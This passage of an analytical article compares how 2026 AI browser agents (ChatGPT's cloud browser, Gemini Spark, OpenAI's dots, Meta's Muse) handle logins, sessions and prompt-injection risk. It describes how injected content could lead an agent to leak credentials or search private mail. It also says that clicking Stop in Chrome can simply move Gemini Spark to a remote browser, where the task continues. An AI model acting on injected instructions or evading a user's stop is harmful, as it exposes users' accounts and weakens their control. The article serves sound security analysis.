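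OpenAI did not cite security as a reason for closing Atlas. The company said in its announcement that the new features "build on what we learned from Atlas", and James Sun of OpenAI, quoted by Android Authority, said it was retiring Atlas in light of the updates. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to OpenAI merging ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex into one app, and cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic.

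In its instructions for Atlas users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI mentions security only as a reason to leave a browser that might stop receiving updates. That doesn't rule out a security motive for closing Atlas, since a company might not advertise one. The replacements for Atlas are better evidence. OpenAI would have had little reason to expand an extension that puts an agent in a user's logged-in Chrome browser if it had closed Atlas mainly because such agents were too risky.

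The routine work of keeping a browser secure may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI noted in the same instructions that browsers need continual security maintenance, and Trail of Bits had found that many browsers with built-in agents were behind on their patches. Google does most of that maintenance when the agent is an extension. But OpenAI still has to maintain the browser in its desktop app, so this can explain only part of the decision.

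### How ChatGPT's remote browser gained logins

When OpenAI launched the cloud browser in July, it was more limited than Operator, whose takeover mode had let users sign in. The cloud browser worked only on public pages and couldn't use a password manager or complete a payment. It could save cookies, but OpenAI said they did not let users browse while signed in.

OpenAI didn't explain the restriction but said it applied "at launch", which suggests the company planned to lift it. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change to 25 August, 47 days after the launch and 16 days after Atlas was due to stop working.

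In July, OpenAI's example tasks included checking restaurant availability and asking businesses for quotes through public forms. Its current examples include comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software.

If the tenant asks ChatGPT to find the landlord's email, the login now works as follows, according to OpenAI:

1. ChatGPT asks permission to open the webmail site, unless the tenant has changed the default setting or already allowed the site.
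2. ChatGPT reaches the login page and pauses. A separate review model checks the sign-in request, and the place where the tenant's details would go, for signs of phishing.
3. ChatGPT presents a secure form. The tenant can check the site's address and a preview of the login form, or inspect the live page.
4. The tenant enters a username and password, and a security code if the site requires one. The form sends the credentials directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.
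5. The webmail site gives the remote browser a session cookie, and ChatGPT resumes the task in the signed-in mailbox.
6. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires or the tenant clears the site's data in ChatGPT's settings.

With takeover mode, it was largely up to the user to spot a fake sign-in page. A misled agent could open a convincing copy of the webmail page and ask the tenant to sign in, and a tenant who trusted the agent might not check the address. The review model might catch a fake that the user misses, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often it does.

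Hiding the password from the model prevents a prompt injection from making the model repeat it to an attacker. It may also protect the account's most important settings, since many sites ask for the password again before changing them. But the agent can still read and send the tenant's mail in the open session.

In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer confirmed that the session persists by signing in to two sites from an iPhone and then using both from a Mac. This suggests that sessions belong to the user's ChatGPT account and not to a particular device. If so, an intruder who got into that account could probably use every site still signed in there, without needing prompt injection.

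The test also showed that logging in to sites through a remote browser was still awkward, as it had been with Operator. The reviewer couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on the Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and in other cases the takeover screen froze. Logging in to Apple's dashboard for affiliate links took several CAPTCHAs.

Sites have more control over ChatGPT's cloud browser than over Comet, whose agent Perplexity chose not to identify. OpenAI tells site owners that the cloud browser digitally signs its requests, so a site can verify that they come from ChatGPT. OpenAI accepts that each site decides whether to admit this traffic. When a site refuses, OpenAI suggests that users open the page in their own browser.

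### Gemini Spark's two browsers

Google instead connected its agent Gemini Spark to the user's own Chrome on 30 July 2026, three weeks after OpenAI announced the end of Atlas. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) write in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that Spark can, with permission, use the user's logged-in accounts and saved passwords. One of their examples, scheduling viewings for apartments the user has saved, is close to the tenant's errand.

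Coimbra and Dsilva, who manage products at Google, say the Chrome connection extends Spark's existing web browsing, which had presumably relied on the remote browser. The connection launched first in the United States. Google also kept the remote browser, so Spark can now reach a site in two ways.

| | User's own Chrome | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| Existing logins | Every site the user is signed in to | None from the user's Chrome |
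| When a site requires a login | Spark can use Google Password Manager, with permission | The task stops until the user takes over |
| If the user closes the laptop | Spark might switch to the remote browser | The task can continue |
| Where browsing data may remain | On the user's computer | On the remote machine |

Spark can work in Chrome only while the browser is open on a computer that is awake, but it can switch between Chrome and the remote browser during a task. If the tenant closes the laptop after Spark has found the landlord's email but before it has booked the viewing, Spark might continue in the remote browser, where it could fill in a public booking form. If the agency's portal required a login, Spark would stop and wait for the tenant.

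After the tenant signed in to the remote browser, the same errand might have left login sessions in both that browser and their own. Google tells users that both browsers can hold their browsing data, but doesn't say how long a login in the remote one lasts.

The ability to switch browsers also makes the agent harder to stop. If the user clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini looks for another way to continue the task, which may be the remote browser. To cancel the task completely, the user has to click Stop in Spark's own text box. Someone who clicks Stop in Chrome because the agent is doing something suspicious may therefore only move it to the remote browser. The agent would then lose access to the sessions in Chrome, but it might already have read private messages or a malicious page.

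Google already had a remote browser that could keep working after the user closed the laptop, so connecting Spark to Chrome made sense mainly because of what Chrome contained, including the user's logins. Google restricted Spark's use of Chrome by requiring users to approve the first connection, confirm each task that involves browsing before it starts, and complete payments themselves.

### Dots and saved passwords

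OpenAI put its next agents, called dots, on remote computers. *Introducing dots*, published on 29 September 2026, describes them as "always-on agents" that can work on their own. Each has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects. For dots, OpenAI did present the separate computer as a form of protection. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) includes a protected workspace for each dot among the safety measures, along with a separate check before a dot acts.

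On 2 December, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT dots sign in to websites with the user's saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's release notes and help pages, says a login can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, a connected 1Password vault or the password manager on the user's phone. With 1Password, the user picks a login, checks the site's address and approves the sign-in. OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires, so the user doesn't have to approve a login on every visit.

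The user must take over from the dot for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. OpenAI also designed it to ask the user before making a payment or booking.

Saved logins make it easier for a remote browser to accumulate sessions. The nuisance of typing a password for each site discouraged users from signing the agent in to accounts they didn't need. If the tenant keeps all 12 logins in 1Password, the agent can now sign in to each account after a single approval, so the remote browser could lose its initial advantage sooner.

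It is also harder to say which accounts a dot doesn't need, because an agent with such broad responsibilities could have a use for almost any account. To book one viewing, an agent needs the mailbox and perhaps the agency's portal. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of continuing work, such as watching for suitable apartments or catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill. In another example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. For that, it needs a record of the purchase, perhaps from a receipt in the mailbox.

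A dot that works every day will also read more pages and messages than an agent used for a single errand, so it is more likely to encounter a prompt injection. The user may not be watching when it does. The 2 December update added a view of background work where users can stop or redirect a task, but they have to think to open it.

A planned OpenAI feature could make some logins unnecessary. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots will have their own email addresses, so that users can forward particular threads to them. The tenant could then send the dot the landlord's message without giving it access to the rest of the mailbox. Strangers might also send malicious messages to the address, unless OpenAI restricts who can write to it.

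OpenAI attributed its limits on who could use dots more to computing power than to isolation. It first offered them only to Pro subscribers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used them. In December OpenAI said better efficiency had allowed it to extend dots to the cheaper Plus plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the expansion as a move against a competitor.

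### How Muse reaches accounts

That competitor, Meta's Muse, reaches many accounts without a browser session. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), published when Meta launched the agent on 8 September 2026, each user gets a dedicated virtual machine in the cloud with a browser. But Muse connects to email and other services mainly through connectors, which use the interfaces that those services provide for software. Muse can also write its own connectors for services that have such an interface.

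The agent works in an isolated cell within the virtual machine, where it processes untrusted material such as emails and web pages. The services that handle credentials and safety checks run in a separate part of the machine, outside the cell. According to Mathrubhumi, the agent uses surrogate tokens in place of the real credentials. If the agent is tricked, it therefore has no real password to give away, and a stolen token should not work elsewhere.

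A program called Sentinel checks whatever leaves the virtual machine, and the agent can't override it. Mathrubhumi reports that Sentinel halts the agent when it tries to transfer money, buy something or send an email. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, writes that the company designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. This is close to what the NCSC had recommended.

But Meta has isolated Muse from users' credentials more than from their accounts. SiliconANGLE reports that Muse needs to connect to users' email, calendar, financial and health apps. If a user connects a mailbox, a prompt injection could still make Muse search it for private information, and Sentinel would then have to stop that information from leaving. A connector can give an agent narrower access than a session cookie, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it, depending on the service and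 what the user grants.

Muse probably signs in to some websites as well. Amazon objected in September that Muse appeared to store Amazon customers' credentials, which suggests that it was accessing accounts on a site that had not agreed to a connector. 1Password (2026) says it is working with Muse, Claude and OpenAI, among others, on a system that lets agents sign in without seeing passwords.

Meta doesn't expect the design to stop every attack. It offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

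### Hidden passwords and open accounts

Vendors have become much more careful with passwords since 2024. Anthropic's early instructions for computer use let developers put passwords in the prompt. By July 2026, 1Password could supply a login to Claude without the credentials reaching the model (Constantin, 2026, *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*). OpenAI and Meta have since built similar protection into their own agents.

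Aashish Tripathi, 1Password's chief product officer, said in October that an agent should be able to do its job "without getting permanent access to everything behind the account". That would take narrower or shorter sessions as well as hidden passwords.

### Restored isolation or relocated access

Vendors may have seen the danger of logged-in browsers and built these products to restore isolation. They may instead have kept the access to accounts and changed only where the browser ran. The products don't all support the same interpretation.

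| Product | Where the agent works | Accounts within reach | What the choice supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser, July to August 2026 | OpenAI's computers | None through the browser | Restored isolation |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser since 25 August | OpenAI's computers | Those the user signs in to, until the sessions end | Access kept, device isolation restored |
| ChatGPT's desktop browser | User's computer | Those the user signs in to in the app | Access kept, with a separate set of sessions |
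| ChatGPT's Chrome extension | User's Chrome | Those already open in Chrome | Access kept, with no return to isolation |
| Gemini Spark since 30 July | User's Chrome or a remote browser | Those open in Chrome, or those the user signs in to remotely | Access added to a remote agent |
| Dots since 2 December | A remote computer for each dot | Connected apps and approved logins | Access kept, device isolation restored |
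| Muse | A remote computer for each user | Connected services, and probably some logins | Broad access, with credentials kept from the agent |

Only the first version of ChatGPT's cloud browser clearly fits the idea of restored isolation, and OpenAI added logins within seven weeks. The company probably didn't intend that version as a lasting response to prompt injection, because it didn't explain why the agent should stay signed out.

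Besides restoring device isolation, the remote products start without the user's everyday sessions and let the user decide which accounts to add. The only comparable options in Atlas were logged-out mode and a fresh installation in which the user signed in to very little.

Vendors also had a practical reason to use remote computers, since an always-on agent has to keep running when its user closes their laptop. That would have appealed even to a company that didn't care about isolation, so the browser's location is weak evidence that vendors' priorities changed.

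OpenAI keeps the user's session by default after the agent finishes a task, "so you do not need to sign in each time". It could have deleted each session and still offered both logins and background work. The default favors convenience over account isolation, although more isolation would have added only modest inconvenience. There is also a security argument for keeping sessions, because people who have to sign in constantly may become careless about where they enter a password, but OpenAI's stated reason is convenience. A user who wants to end the agent's access to a mailbox after it books a viewing has to clear the session by hand.
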